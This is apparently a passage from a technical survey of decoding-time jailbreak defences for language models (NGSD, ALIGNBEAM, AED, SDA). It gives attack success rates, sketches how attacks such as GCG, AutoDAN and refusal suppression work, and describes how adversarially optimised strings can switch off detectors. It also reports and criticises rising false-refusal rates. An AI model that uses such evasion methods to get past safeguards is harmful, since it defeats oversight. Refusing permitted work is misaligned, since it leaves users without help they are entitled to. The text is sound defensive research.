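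Shen and colleagues used the same small experts as SSD and ran both methods on three larger models. The last column shows the false refusal rate on the harmless but suspicious-looking prompts of *FalseReject*, calculated from the published share of useful answers.

| Model and method | PAIR attack success | Prefilling (20 tokens) attack success | GSM8K, correct answers | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
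| Vicuna 7B, no correction | 76% | 67.3% | 21.5% | 20.8% |
| Vicuna 7B, SSD | 28% | 32.1% | 13.6% | 33.8% |
| Vicuna 7B, NGSD | 6% | 3.9% | 17.8% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no correction | 10% | 49.4% | 81.5% | 78.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SSD | 4% | 4.9% | 69.1% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, NGSD | 2% | 3.6% | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3 8B, no correction | 26% | 2.7% | 93.2% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, SSD | 22% | 0.9% | 93.3% | 53.9% |
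| Qwen3 8B, NGSD | 8% | 1.2% | 93.3% | 54.9% |

NGSD blocked attacks on Vicuna much better than SSD and reduced maths performance less. Part of the gap may come from how Shen and colleagues ran SSD. In their test, SSD let through 32% of prefilling attacks on Vicuna, compared with only 10% in the original SSD paper.

They also state that NGSD improves safety without increasing false refusals, but in their own results the false refusal rate rose by 5 to 15 percentage points on all three models. This is a particularly poor trade for Qwen3, which already resisted almost all prefilling attacks without NGSD.

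The self-rating matters more for usefulness than for safety. Without it, and with $\alpha$ and the threshold both fixed at 0.75, the accumulator kept the success rates of three jailbreaks on Vicuna at 2% or below. But no fixed $\alpha$ gave both good safety and good usefulness.

Shen and colleagues' evidence for the accumulator itself is weaker than it looks, because they compared it with a moving average at the same thresholds even though the two are on different scales. A standard moving average multiplies each new distance by $1/\tau$ before adding it. Apart from the resets, it equals the accumulator divided by $\tau$, and it can never exceed 1. At a threshold of 1.0, GCG attacks succeeded 96% of the time with the moving average and 4% with the accumulator. At a threshold of 0.5, the moving average blocked every GCG attack too, although PAIR still succeeded 14% of the time, compared with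 2% for the accumulator.

Repeated corrections can also keep an answer from ending properly. In one published example, SSD began to comply with a harmful request, broke off, and then repeated the same refusal over and over. Shen and colleagues attribute such loops to corrections that make the end marker less likely relative to refusal phrases. NGSD therefore includes a separate rule that allows at most 128 more tokens after a refusal phrase is detected.

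### Other signals for switching the correction on

Running an expert at every step to measure disagreement takes computation even when the system corrects nothing. Instead of an expert, *TrajGuard* (2026) uses the base model's hidden states, the internal vectors from which the model computes its logits. It intervenes if their path over successive tokens indicates growing risk.

Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* that many corrections change answers that would have been safe anyway, which hurts helpfulness and style. Their method removes tokens that fail a safety criterion, with a mathematical upper bound on the probability of such false interventions. A developer sets that bound through a single threshold, whereas NGSD's threshold has no such guarantee.

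### ALIGNBEAM: an expert with a different vocabulary

The experts in SafeDecoding, SSD and NGSD must share the base model's vocabulary. Specialist models often lose their safety training when developers fine-tune them on medical or financial text, but there may be no small, safe model with the same vocabulary to correct them. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) solve this problem in ALIGNBEAM by translating the safe model's tokens through ordinary text.

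At each corrected step, the system takes the safe model's 50 most probable tokens, turns each into text, and splits that text into tokens again with the base model's vocabulary. If the result is a single token, its new value is

$$\alpha\,p_{\text{safe}}+(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{base}}$$

with $\alpha=0.5$ by default. If the text splits into several tokens, the default is to drop it. This affects about 12% of the safe model's tokens when the two models come from different families. The system then rescales the remaining values. Tokens outside the safe model's top 50 cannot be chosen at all.

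Dropping tokens can weaken the correction. Suppose the safe model gives "Sorry" 0.60, "Unfortunately" 0.25 and "Sure" 0.05, while the base model gives "Sure" 0.70 and "Sorry" 0.10. If "Unfortunately" splits into two tokens in the base model's vocabulary, its 0.25 is lost. Averaging the two models' probabilities then gives "Sure" 0.375 and "Sorry" 0.35, so "Sure" ranks first even though the safe model gave the two refusal words a combined 0.85.

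ALIGNBEAM reduces this risk by trying several openings. It starts three drafts from the three highest-valued tokens, so "Sure" and "Sorry" would each get a draft. It extends each draft to six tokens with the mixed probabilities, and then the base model alone finishes all three. A small language model rates the drafts for harm, and the system returns the one rated safest. This makes generation about five to seven times slower.

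Chawla and colleagues used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the safe model for five base models. These are the refusal rates on three sets of harmful requests, before and after the correction:

| Base model | AdvBench | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (no safety training) | 17.5% → 94.4% | 15.0% → 79.6% | 13.3% → 19.7% |
| MedLlama 3 8B | 40.2% → 91.7% | 16.8% → 78.4% | 14.1% → 16.2% |
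| Finance-Llama3 8B | 29.6% → 94.8% | 23.4% → 79.6% | 42.7% → 33.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 11.2% → 80.6% | 12.6% → 63.5% | 11.5% → 15.0% |
| Qwen3 8B Base (same vocabulary) | 91.9% → 95.8% | 61.7% → 80.8% | 16.1% → 20.9% |

The method made large gains on direct requests but did little against WildJailbreak, whose longer prompts spread the harmful content over several sentences. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to correcting only the first six tokens. DeepSeek-Math needed 20 corrected tokens because with six it refused and then answered anyway. Xu and colleagues saw the same failure in SafeDecoding.

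These refusal rates come from phrase matching, which exaggerates the gain on AdvBench because it counts the uncorrected models' incoherent but harmless replies as failures to refuse. On average, a trained judge classified 66.5% of the AdvBench answers as harmless before the correction and 97.2% after it.

Most of the improvement again came from the first few tokens. In a separate test on Llama 3.1 8B with $\alpha=0.85$, choosing among three drafts with no further mixed steps raised the refusal rate on AdvBench from 17.5% to only 30.4%. With three mixed steps it rose to 92.7%, and with twenty to 97.3%.

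On Llama 3.1 8B, a much simpler method performed about as well as ALIGNBEAM, which uses a second model's probabilities. Chawla and colleagues started every answer with a fixed refusal ("I cannot comply with that request because...") and let the model continue. It refused 97.7% of AdvBench prompts and 82.0% of HarmBench prompts, slightly more than with ALIGNBEAM. It also refused 23.7% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, compared with 22.3% with ALIGNBEAM and 11.0% with neither method.

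Refusals on XSTest rose much more, from 5.6% to 40.0%. Chawla and colleagues describe this as over-refusal, but they appear to have included correct refusals of the set's unsafe prompts.

Measured usefulness fell only slightly. DeepSeek-Math's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 77.0% to 76.6%, and MedLlama's accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 13.1% to 12.7%. But these tests used a single draft and a more permissive prompt for the safe model, while the safety tests used three drafts and a safety prompt. The experiments therefore do not show that one configuration achieves both the high refusal rates and the small loss of accuracy.

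The correction can also make a model less safe if the model already refuses well. When Chawla and colleagues applied ALIGNBEAM to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has had safety training, the share of WildJailbreak answers that the judge rated safe fell from 62.2% to 52.0%.

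## Alignment-Enhanced Decoding: the model rereads its answer without the prompt

SafeDecoding and its successors all need a second, safer model. *Alignment-Enhanced Decoding* (AED; Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses only the base model. At each step, the base model processes the text twice, once in full and once without the user's prompt, and the system mixes the two sets of logits. It gives more weight to the logits from the second pass when the full text leaves many next tokens plausible. AED needs no training, only one number that the developer measures in advance on harmless prompts.

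Alignment-Enhanced Decoding is based on the competing-objectives explanation of jailbreaks. Developers train a chat model both to help the user and to avoid harm, and a jailbreak sets these goals against each other. Liu and colleagues expect this conflict to show in the token probabilities. If "Sure" and "Sorry" are both likely openings, the list of plausible first tokens should be longer than usual.

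### The Competitive Index

AED computes the candidate count, $S$, which is the number of tokens that top-p sampling would keep. In the example with "Sure", "Sorry" and "Well", two tokens were enough to reach 0.9, so $S=2$.

Some models spread their probabilities more widely than others, so Liu and colleagues divide the count by $S_t$, the largest count that the same model gives for the first answer token on a set of harmless prompts:

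$$I=\frac{S}{S_t}$$

This is the Competitive Index. If $S_t$ is 20, a prompt with 30 candidates has an index of 1.5. An index above 1 means the prompt leaves more openings plausible than any of the harmless prompts did, which Liu and colleagues treat as a sign of attack.

They report how often the index exceeded 2 under the GCG and AutoDAN jailbreaks. AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm to evolve readable attack prompts.

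| Index above 2 | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 1.1 7B | Guanaco 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 73.5% | 64.6% | 43.3% | 67% | 68% |
| AutoDAN | 48% | 82.7% | 16% | 1% | 37% |

The index was usually close to 0 on harmless prompts. The signal is therefore strong for some combinations of model and attack and almost absent for others, such as Gemma under AutoDAN.

Using the largest count as the reference makes the index fragile. One unusual harmless prompt with 200 plausible openings would set $S_t$ to 200, and an attack would then need more than 200 candidates to stand out. Adding harmless prompts to the calibration set can raise $S_t$ but never lower it, so a larger set can make the defence less sensitive.

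The index also depends on the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the conversation. For Llama 2 under GCG, adding a system prompt that asked for helpful and harmless responses cut the share of attacks above the threshold from 75.5% to 41.5%. Liu and colleagues interpret this as weaker competition between the goals. Because deployed assistants normally have a system prompt, the correction would switch on less often in them unless the developer measures $S_t$ again with that prompt in place.

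### Two readings and a switch

For each of the first 30 tokens of the answer, the system does the following:

1. It runs the base model on the prompt and the answer so far, which gives the ordinary logits $L_{\text{model}}$.
2. It runs the same model on the answer so far, preceded only by the word "Assistant:". Liu and colleagues call the result the post-alignment logits, $L_{\text{post}}$.
3. It counts the candidates in each reading, $S_{\text{model}}$ and $S_{\text{post}}$, and divides both by $S_t$ to get two indices.
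4. It converts the difference between the indices into a weight $c$ between 0 and 1.
5. It mixes the logits, applies the softmax and picks a token.

The mixture is

$$L=(1-c)\,L_{\text{model}}+c\,L_{\text{post}}$$

AED's adjusted logits are $L_{\text{model}}+c\,(L_{\text{post}}-L_{\text{model}})$, which is the general correction with $c$ as the guidance strength. A token's alignment score is how much its logit rises when the prompt is removed. Since $c$ cannot exceed 1, AED never extrapolates beyond the second reading, whereas SafeDecoding at $\alpha=3$ extrapolates far beyond its expert.

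The weight is

$$c=\sigma\big(S_t\,(I_{\text{model}}-I_{\text{post}}-B)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the same function that turned reward gaps into probabilities of preference, and $B$ is a constant bias. Each index is a count divided by $S_t$, and the formula multiplies by $S_t$ again, so the division cancels:

$$c=\sigma\big(S_{\text{model}}-S_{\text{post}}-S_t B\big)$$

The weight therefore depends on the difference between two counts. Calibration on harmless prompts affects the weight only through the term $S_tB$, which sets the point where the correction switches on.

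Suppose the second reading leaves 5 candidates, $S_t$ is 20 and $B$ is 1. With 22 candidates in the full reading, the sum in the brackets is −3 and $c\approx0.05$, so the system hardly changes the logits. With 40 candidates, the sum is 15 and $c$ is almost exactly 1, so the system ignores the user's prompt. Because $c$ rises from 0.05 to 0.95 between 22 and 28 candidates, the method works much like an on-off switch, although Liu and colleagues describe it as adaptive. The prompt with 22 candidates has an index of 1.1, which is above their threshold for a suspected attack, but it gets almost no correction.

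### The weight at which a safe token overtakes a harmful one

Write $m_s$ and $m_h$ for the logits of a safe and a harmful token in the full reading, and $r_s$ and $r_h$ for their logits in the second reading. The two tokens are level when

$$(1-c)\,m_s+c\,r_s=(1-c)\,m_h+c\,r_h$$

Collecting the terms gives $(1-c)(m_h-m_s)=c\,(r_s-r_h)$, and so

$$c^*=\frac{m_h-m_s}{(m_h-m_s)+(r_s-r_h)}$$

The numerator is the harmful token's lead in the full reading, and the second term of the denominator is the safe token's lead in the reading without the prompt. If the harmful and safe tokens have logits of 6 and 4 in the full reading, and 3 and 5 without the prompt, both leads are 2 and $c^*=0.5$. At that weight, both tokens have a combined logit of 4.5. At $c=0.8$, the safe token has 4.8 and the harmful one 3.6, so the safe token is about three times as likely.

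The numerator in Equation 13 of the paper is $m_s-m_h$, but it should be $m_h-m_s$. With these logits, the printed version would give −0.5, which is not a valid weight. The rest of the argument depends on the corrected form.

Liu and colleagues conclude that $c$ will always exceed $c^*$ under a jailbreak, because a large index pushes $c$ towards 1. This conclusion holds only if the safe token scores higher than the harmful one in the second reading, which they assume at the start. If the logits after rereading were 5 for the harmful token and 3 for the safe one, the harmful token would stay ahead at every weight. Since $c$ is usually close to 0 or 1, the exact value of $c^*$ seldom matters. The defence depends on whether $c$ moves close to 1 under attack and whether the second reading is safer, which only experiments can settle.

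### Rejection rates under attack

Besides GCG and AutoDAN, Liu and colleagues tested an in-context attack (ICA) and refusal suppression. ICA puts an example of a harmful question and its answer before the real request, and refusal suppression tells the model not to use the usual wording of a refusal. The table gives the rejection rate, the share of attacks the model refuses, without and with AED.

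| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | ICA | Refusal suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 75.5% → 92.5% | 43.5% → 79.5% | 100% → 100% | 54.0% → 91.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 60.0% → 93.6% | 45.5% → 76.3% | 0% → 95.0% | 43.6% → 70.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 73.3% → 85.0% | 74.0% → 90.0% | 96.0% → 100% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 62.0% → 80.0% | 22.0% → 34.0% | 92.0% → 98.0% | 92.0% → 94.0% |
| Guanaco 7B | 66.0% → 86.0% | 40.0% → 76.0% | 100% → 100% | 89.0% → 89.0% |

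The rejection rate rose from 66% to 86% on average across the 20 combinations. The largest gain was on Vicuna under ICA, where the uncorrected model refused nothing. ICA works entirely through the example in the prompt, and the model doesn't see the prompt when it rereads its answer.

AED did worst on Gemma under AutoDAN, where two-thirds of the attacks still succeeded. The index exceeded 2 in only 1% of those attacks, so the switch probably stayed off most of the time. But the index does not explain all the variation. Under AutoDAN, it exceeded 2 less often for Guanaco than for Vicuna, yet Guanaco's rejection rate rose slightly more.

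The most relevant competitor was Self-Defense, in which the model checks whether its finished answer is harmful. It averaged 76% on the same 20 combinations. Liu and colleagues used the attacked model as its own judge, which keeps the comparison fair in terms of resources but puts Self-Defense at a disadvantage. *Defending Against Alignment-Breaking Attacks via Robustly Aligned LLM* (2023) found that the same check blocked attacks better with GPT-3.5 as the judge.

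The two methods also seem to have been tested on different sets of prompts. Vicuna's rejection rates with AED under GCG, AutoDAN and refusal suppression match fractions of 110 prompts (93.6% is 103 out of 110), while its rates with Self-Defense match fractions of 90. This would explain why Vicuna's rejection rate under AutoDAN was lower with Self-Defense (33.3%) than with no defence (45.5%), since a filter placed after the model can only add refusals. The ten-point gap between the averages is therefore only a rough comparison of the two methods.

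Another competing defence, a filter that blocks prompts with unusually high perplexity, scored 0% on almost everything except GCG. But it also scored 0% on plain harmful requests that Llama 2 refused every time without any defence. Its figures evidently count only the prompts the filter blocked, not the model's own refusals, so they can't be compared with AED's.

### Harmless prompts

Liu and colleagues measured refusals on three harmless datasets: MMLU (exam questions), GSM8K (maths problems) and Alpaca (general instructions). They define their measure, the Not Rejection Rate, as the share of prompts not rejected, but they also describe it as the likelihood of wrongly refusing a harmless prompt and say that lower is better. Under the definition, Vicuna's score of 0.0% on GSM8K would mean that it refused every problem. The published figures make sense only as false refusal rates, which are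 the opposite of what the definition describes.

On that interpretation, AED changed the false refusal rate by two percentage points or less in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. The exception was Guanaco on Alpaca, where the rate rose from 2% to 8%. The sample was small, and its exact size is unclear. The paper mentions 90 prompts per dataset, but 2% and 8% of 90 are not whole numbers. Both figures fit a set of 50, in which case Guanaco went from one refusal to four. Self-Defense sometimes caused many more false refusals. With Llama 3, it refused 33.3% of the Alpaca prompts, compared with 2.0% for AED.

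These datasets were an easy test for AED, because Liu and colleagues also used them to calculate $S_t$. No prompt in the calibration set can have a first-token count above $S_t$. So with a bias of 1, the weight $c$ for the first token can't exceed 0.27 on these prompts, and would usually be far lower. A fairer test would use harmless prompts from other datasets, especially suspicious-looking ones such as those in XSTest.

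A refusal count also doesn't measure whether the answers are right. The questions in MMLU and GSM8K have correct answers, and a correction that doesn't depend on the question could easily produce a wrong answer without a refusal.

### Does a long list of candidates show a conflict?

An example in the paper casts doubt on this. For Llama 2 under a jailbreak, Liu and colleagues list the 18 most probable first tokens. "I" has a probability of 26%, "Hello" 10%, and "Hey" and "Hi" about 4% each. "Yes" has 1.1% and "Sure" 0.9%. None of the 18 is clearly a refusal, although "I" could begin "I cannot". This looks more like a model that has found no clear request in the prompt than one caught between helping and refusing. The harmless prompt they show for comparison, "Hi" with a system prompt, has an unusually predictable answer, and the model replies "Hello" with a probability of 89%.

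The count can also miss a real conflict, as these invented cases show for $p=0.9$:

| Situation | Probabilities of the first token | Candidate count |
|---|---|---|
| Open conflict | "Sure" 0.50, "Sorry" 0.45 | 2 |
| Harmless request for a random word | 50 words at 0.02 each | 45 |
| Compliance with a long tail | "Sure" 0.85, 200 other tokens sharing 0.15 | 68 |

With the earlier settings ($S_{\text{post}}=5$, $S_t=20$ and $B=1$), the open conflict gets no correction, while the request for a random word gets the full correction. In the second case, the model would choose its first token after seeing only "Assistant:", so it might greet the user instead of giving a word.

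Subtracting $S_{\text{post}}$ prevents some mistakes of this kind. After "My name is", hundreds of tokens are plausible with or without the prompt, so the two counts largely cancel. The subtraction doesn't help when the uncertainty comes from the prompt.

Evidence from other groups supports the pattern on some models but not the explanation. Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*, compared 1,000 harmless and attacked prompts. The harmless ones usually had one or two likely first tokens, while the attacked ones had more candidates and higher entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread. Their detector gives a small classifier the 50 highest log-probabilities at each of the first five positions, so it can learn patterns that a single count would hide.

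In *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler signal, the probability of the most likely first token, on three of the models that Liu and colleagues used. They report the AUC, which here is the chance that this probability is lower for a random attack prompt than for a random harmless one. Guessing would score 0.5. For AutoDAN prompts, the AUC was 0.87 on Llama 2 7B and 0.66 on Guanaco 7B, but only 0.16 on Vicuna 7B, where attack prompts usually produced the higher probability.

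But AED's index exceeded 2 in 83% of AutoDAN attacks on Vicuna. Both results can be true if those attacks produce one dominant token and a long tail of unlikely ones, as in the last row of the table of invented cases. A high index would then occur when the model was already very likely to comply, which is the opposite of what the theory of competing objectives predicts.

Chen and colleagues offer two further explanations for low confidence where it does occur. The model may still be resisting the harmful request, which is the explanation AED relies on, or the attack prompt may be unlike anything in the training data, which makes the first token hard to predict. A candidate count does not show which explanation is right, and the second would also apply to harmless but unusual prompts.

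An attacker could also lower the count. GCG already searches for a string that makes a chosen opening, such as "Sure, here is", as probable as possible. If the search gave this opening more than $p$ of the probability, $S_{\text{model}}$ would be 1 and the correction would switch off. Liu and colleagues ran the attacks with their standard settings, so none of them targeted the index. When Chen and colleagues optimised GCG strings against their own confidence-based detector, its AUC on Vicuna 7B fell to 0.48, no better than guessing. Strings optimised this way on other models were still easy to detect, with AUCs of about 0.9.

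### Is the second reading an evaluation?

Liu and colleagues describe the post-alignment logits as the model's self-evaluation, and point to Self-Defense as evidence that models can recognise their own harmful text. But the method introduced in *LLM Self Defense* (2023) explicitly asks the model a yes-or-no question about whether a text contains harmful content. In AED, the model only predicts how the partial answer would continue if there had been no prompt.

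Up to a constant, the alignment score of a token $v$ is

$$\log p(v\mid \text{answer so far})-\log p(v\mid \text{prompt},\ \text{answer so far})$$

The score measures how much a token depends on the prompt, so even a harmless token gets a low score if the prompt made it more likely. If a user asks for the capital of France, "Paris" scores very badly as a first token, because an answer to an unknown question rarely begins with that word. AED is usable only because the switch normally stays off for harmless prompts.

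The second reading contains the least information at the first token, which determines whether most models comply. At that point it contains only "Assistant:", with no sign of a dangerous request. A few tokens later, the answer may have named the topic. The model then processes the harmful subject without the attack string, and its safety training may work normally. This is the best case for the method, and it is consistent with the large gain on Vicuna under ICA.

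But a model that has begun to comply usually keeps complying, so when it rereads "Sure, here is how to" without the prompt, it might well continue with instructions.

A more mundane explanation for the higher rejection rates is that, without the prompt, the model may lose track of the request and write something generic. That would also prevent harm, but the user would get a polite, irrelevant reply instead of the refusal or careful answer the request needed. Telling these mechanisms apart would require reading the answers, but the rejection rate comes from an automatic search for phrases.

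### What the refusal phrases miss

Liu and colleagues count an answer as a refusal if it contains any phrase from a list of more than 100. Many are real refusals, such as "I cannot" and "My apologies", but others appear in all kinds of text, including "As a", "it must", "Please note that" and "illegal". Bomb-making instructions that included the sentence "As a first step, buy the following" would count as a successful defence, as would a hacking guide that mentioned that hacking is illegal.

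Some of the phrases on the refusal list, such as "I'm here to assist" and "As an AI", are also what a chat model might write when it has no request to answer. If the second reading makes the model's replies generic, they will often be counted as refusals. The list also includes "helpful and not harmful", which appears word for word in the system prompt used for Llama 2, so a model that only repeated its instructions would be counted as resisting an attack.

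The list can also err in the other direction, because a refusal in unusual words counts as a successful attack. The refusal suppression attack asks for such wording. These errors affect the results both with and without AED, but they cancel only if AED doesn't change the style of the answers. Since AED is meant to change what the model writes, they may not cancel.

Liu and colleagues raise a related problem with SafeDecoding. They ran it on Llama 2 with 50 AutoDAN prompts and let the answers run to 512 tokens. The average harm rating was 3.92 out of 5, whereas the original paper had reported 1, meaning no harm. They suggest that the original experiments did not fully take the whole answers into account, so they left SafeDecoding out of their main comparison. Their own rejection rates have a similar weakness. AED stops correcting after 30 tokens (which is why it adds only about 4% to the generation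 time), and an answer counts as a rejection if it contains a single listed phrase, even if harmful instructions follow it.

### Later use

Independent tests of AED are hard to find. *SoK* (2026) compares 16 defences, including SafeDecoding and a self-evaluation method, but not AED. Zhao and colleagues also include those two methods in their baselines, but not AED. The rejection rates above come only from AED's developers, who tested it on models from 2023 and 2024.

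Research on related signals has moved away from a fixed threshold on overall uncertainty. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, measured entropy at each token of the prompt, using newer Llama and Qwen models and an older Gemma. The direction in which entropy changed over the prompt was a better indicator of whether a prompt was harmful than the average level, which was of little use. The signal was stronger in the middle layers than at the final one, where AED takes its logits. These findings apply only indirectly to AED, since they concern how models read plain harmful requests, not how they begin an answer under attack.

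In *TERM*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) face the same difficulty with the entropy of the model's attention, which measures how widely the model draws on earlier tokens. They point out that harmless prompts can produce diffuse attention, while short or encoded attacks can produce concentrated attention. Their defence therefore compares each answer with a baseline from its own prompt and accumulates evidence over several tokens before it intervenes strongly. AED partly does this by subtracting the count from the second reading, but its switch point still comes from the single most uncertain prompt in the calibration set, and it decides separately at every token.

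## SDA: a graded first answer sets the strength of the correction

Steering-Driven Distribution Alignment (*SDA*; Xia and Deng, 2025) sets the strength of its correction once per question, based on a grade that a stronger model gives to a complete first answer. Alignment-Enhanced Decoding instead resets the strength at every token, based on a count that may have little to do with harm. To make the correction, SDA has the base model predict each token with and without a written instruction, such as a request to be truthful, then pushes the probabilities further in the direction the instruction already moves them.

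### From a grade to a token

For each question, the system does the following:

1. The base model writes a first answer in the ordinary way.
2. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, grades that answer on a scale up to 100.
3. The system converts the grade $S$ into a factor $a$ between 0 and 1.
4. The base model writes a second answer. At every token it runs once on the question alone, which gives the probabilities $P_1$, and once on the question with the alignment instruction, which gives $P_2$.
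5. The system combines the two, adjusts the temperature and draws a token.

The conversion in step 3 is

$$a=2\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{\,1-100/S}}-\frac{1}{2}\right)$$

A grade of 100 gives $a=0$, a grade of 50 gives 0.46 and a grade of 25 gives 0.91. The curve is flat at the top, so an answer graded 90 still gets only 0.06. The combination in step 5 is

$$\log P=\log P_2+k\,a\,(\log P_2-\log P_1)$$

This is the general correction, with the instructed model as the starting point, the difference between the two predictions as the alignment score and $k\,a$ as the guidance strength. Xia and Deng set $k=2$, so the strength ranges from 0 to almost 2. Their printed equation swaps the two terms of the difference, which would pull the text back towards $P_1$, but their explanation makes the intended direction clear. The instruction stays in the prompt even at a strength of 0, so SDA never returns to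 the uncorrected model.

The temperature depends on how much the instruction changes the prediction at that token:

$$T=0.6\times 0.5^{\,\mathrm{JS}(P_1,P_2)/0.01}$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric version of the KL divergence that ranges from 0 for identical distributions to about 0.69 for distributions with no tokens in common. The temperature starts at 0.6 and halves with every 0.01 increase in divergence, down to a minimum of 0.2.

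Suppose that for a harmful question the base model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.60, "Sorry" 0.30 and "Well" 0.10, and that the instruction changes these to 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. The divergence between the two distributions is 0.013, which lowers the temperature to 0.24. The table shows the probability of "Sorry" with and without this reduction in temperature. The uncorrected model at temperature 0.6 would give "Sorry" a probability of 0.23.

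| Grade of the first answer | $a$ | Strength | "Sorry" at temperature 0.6 | "Sorry" at temperature 0.24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| 25 | 0.91 | 1.81 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

The temperature reaches its floor at a divergence of 0.016, about 2% of the maximum, so the cooling works almost like a switch. Cooling also favours whichever token is ahead, which may not be the one that the instruction made more likely. If the first answer got a grade of 100, and the instruction raises "Sorry" from 0.10 to 0.30 while "Sure" falls from 0.90 to 0.70, lowering the temperature from 0.6 to 0.2 reduces the chance of sampling "Sorry" from 0.20 to 0.01.

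Using the grade this way is also odd because it describes the first answer, while the user receives the second. Xia and Deng describe no rule for keeping a first answer that did well. Suppose a model answers a request harmfully 30% of the time without the instruction and 20% of the time with it. The first answer is then safe in 70% of cases. If those safe answers get grades near 100, the second answers have almost no protection beyond the instruction, so about 20% of them would be harmful. In about 14% of all cases, the user would therefore receive a harmful answer even though the system already had a safe one.

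### What "64.4%" measures

Xia and Deng tested eight open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters: three Llama 2 chat models, two Vicuna models and three Qwen models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. They put the average gain at 64.4% for helpfulness, 30% for honesty and only 11.5% for harmlessness. These figures do not mean that the answers became 64.4% more helpful. GPT-4.1 scored the answers with and without SDA from 0 to 100, and the "win rate" is

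$$\omega=\frac{\text{wins}-\text{losses}}{\text{wins}+\text{losses}+\text{ties}}$$

A difference of one point or less counts as a tie, and a lead of two points counts as much as a lead of sixty. If each tie counted as half a win, as in the LLMdoctor results, the three figures would be about 82%, 65% and 56%, where 50% means no difference.

The other comparison was with Aligner, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 50,000 examples to rewrite other models' answers. The table gives win rates averaged over the eight base models. The filtered results leave out questions that a model answered with gibberish or something irrelevant.

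| Test | Against base model, all | Against base model, filtered | Against Aligner, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy in emotional conversations | 81.7% | 88.3% | 83.0% |
| Dialogue summaries | 40.7% | 40.4% | 56.5% |
| Honesty, TruthfulQA | 28.4% | 30.0% | 28.7% |
| Harmlessness, BeaverTails | 13.1% | 12.0% | −0.5% |
| Harmlessness, HarmfulQA | 9.8% | 9.1% | −1.6% |
| Usefulness of answers to harmful questions, BeaverTails | 37.7% | 51.6% | 38.1% |
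| Usefulness of answers to harmful questions, HarmfulQA | 46.8% | 57.6% | 50.7% |

The helpfulness figure is the average of the first two rows after filtering, so most of it comes from a warmer tone in replies to people who are sad or angry. Harmlessness improved far less. Some of the base models, especially Llama 2, already had extensive safety training, which left less room for improvement.

SDA and Aligner nearly tie on harmlessness overall, but the results vary widely between models. SDA beat Aligner by 8 to 13 points on all three Llama 2 models, but lost by 17 and 25 points on Vicuna 7B. SDA relies on what the base model has learned about harmless answers, whereas Aligner learned this in its own training, so SDA would be expected to do worse on models with less safety training.

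The last two rows deserve more attention than the paper gives them. In these tests, the instruction was to avoid "overly cautious language" and give step-by-step guidance, and the judge rated usefulness regardless of safety. Xia and Deng present the gains as flexible control, but the gains also mean that SDA was much more reliable at making answers to harmful questions more useful than at making them harmless. The formula amplifies any instruction it is given, so its safety depends on who writes the instruction.

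### How far the evaluation can be trusted

GPT-4.1 grades the first answer and also judges the corrected one. If it favors long, warm replies, it will give curt first answers low grades, which strengthens the correction, and then score the corrected answers highly for being long and warm. Human raters or a different judge could have tested for this bias, but the experiments used neither.

A larger problem is that Xia and Deng wrote the alignment instructions from the judging criteria. For summaries, they even tell the model to make sure its output "would score highly on clarity, relevance, and completeness", while the base model gets no such hint. SDA adds both the instruction and the correction, but the experiments include no run with the instruction alone, so an unknown part of every gain in the table could come from prompting alone.

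The prompts for the harmlessness test, as printed in the appendix, do not cover harm. The prompt for grading the first answer is about the quality of a dialogue summary, and the prompt for the final judgment is about truthfulness. This may be a copying error, but if the experiments used these prompts, the 11.5% does not measure harmlessness.

Xia and Deng justify filtering the results on the grounds that base models sometimes write gibberish. Removing the base model's failures should shrink SDA's advantage, and on one Qwen model it did, turning a 21.1% harmlessness gain on HarmfulQA into a 0.7% loss. On Vicuna, however, filtering helped SDA. For Vicuna 13B on BeaverTails, the usefulness win rate rose from 7.8% to 60.1%, which is possible only if the filter removed at least 32% of the questions and SDA did badly on those. One published example of an excluded answer is a garbled copy of the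 alignment instruction, which the uncorrected model never receives. The filter therefore seems to have removed many of SDA's own failures, so the unfiltered results are the better guide to what users would get.

A milder form of the same leak appears in a sample answer about black cats. The base model replied "Oh my whiskers!" and offered to make friends with the cat. SDA's answer is correct that crossing a black cat's path has no inherent significance, but it adds a lecture about relying "only on credible sources and verified knowledge". The model's instruction was to rely only on verified knowledge. Because SDA amplifies every change that the instruction causes, it can make the model talk about the instruction's subject. Self-debiasing avoids this by using its second prompt only to find tokens to penalise.

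SDA writes a complete extra answer and then takes two forward passes for each token of the second one. If the two answers are equally long, that makes three passes per token of the final answer, where ordinary decoding needs one, and this doesn't count GPT-4.1's grading. Xia and Deng nevertheless state that SDA requires no extra computation. The user sees nothing until the first answer is finished and graded, and the paper's limitations section concedes that the outside grader may add delay. A developer who can send every question to GPT-4.1 might instead ask it for the answer, though a grade takes far fewer tokens to write.

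### What the ablations leave open

The ablations, which test parts of the method separately, cover only Llama 2 7B. Without the temperature rule, the correction's win rates against the base model were 57.9% for helpfulness, 25.9% for honesty and 5.3% for harmlessness. The full method did better than this reduced version by 17.9% on helpfulness and 5.7% on honesty, but worse by 2.1% on harmlessness.

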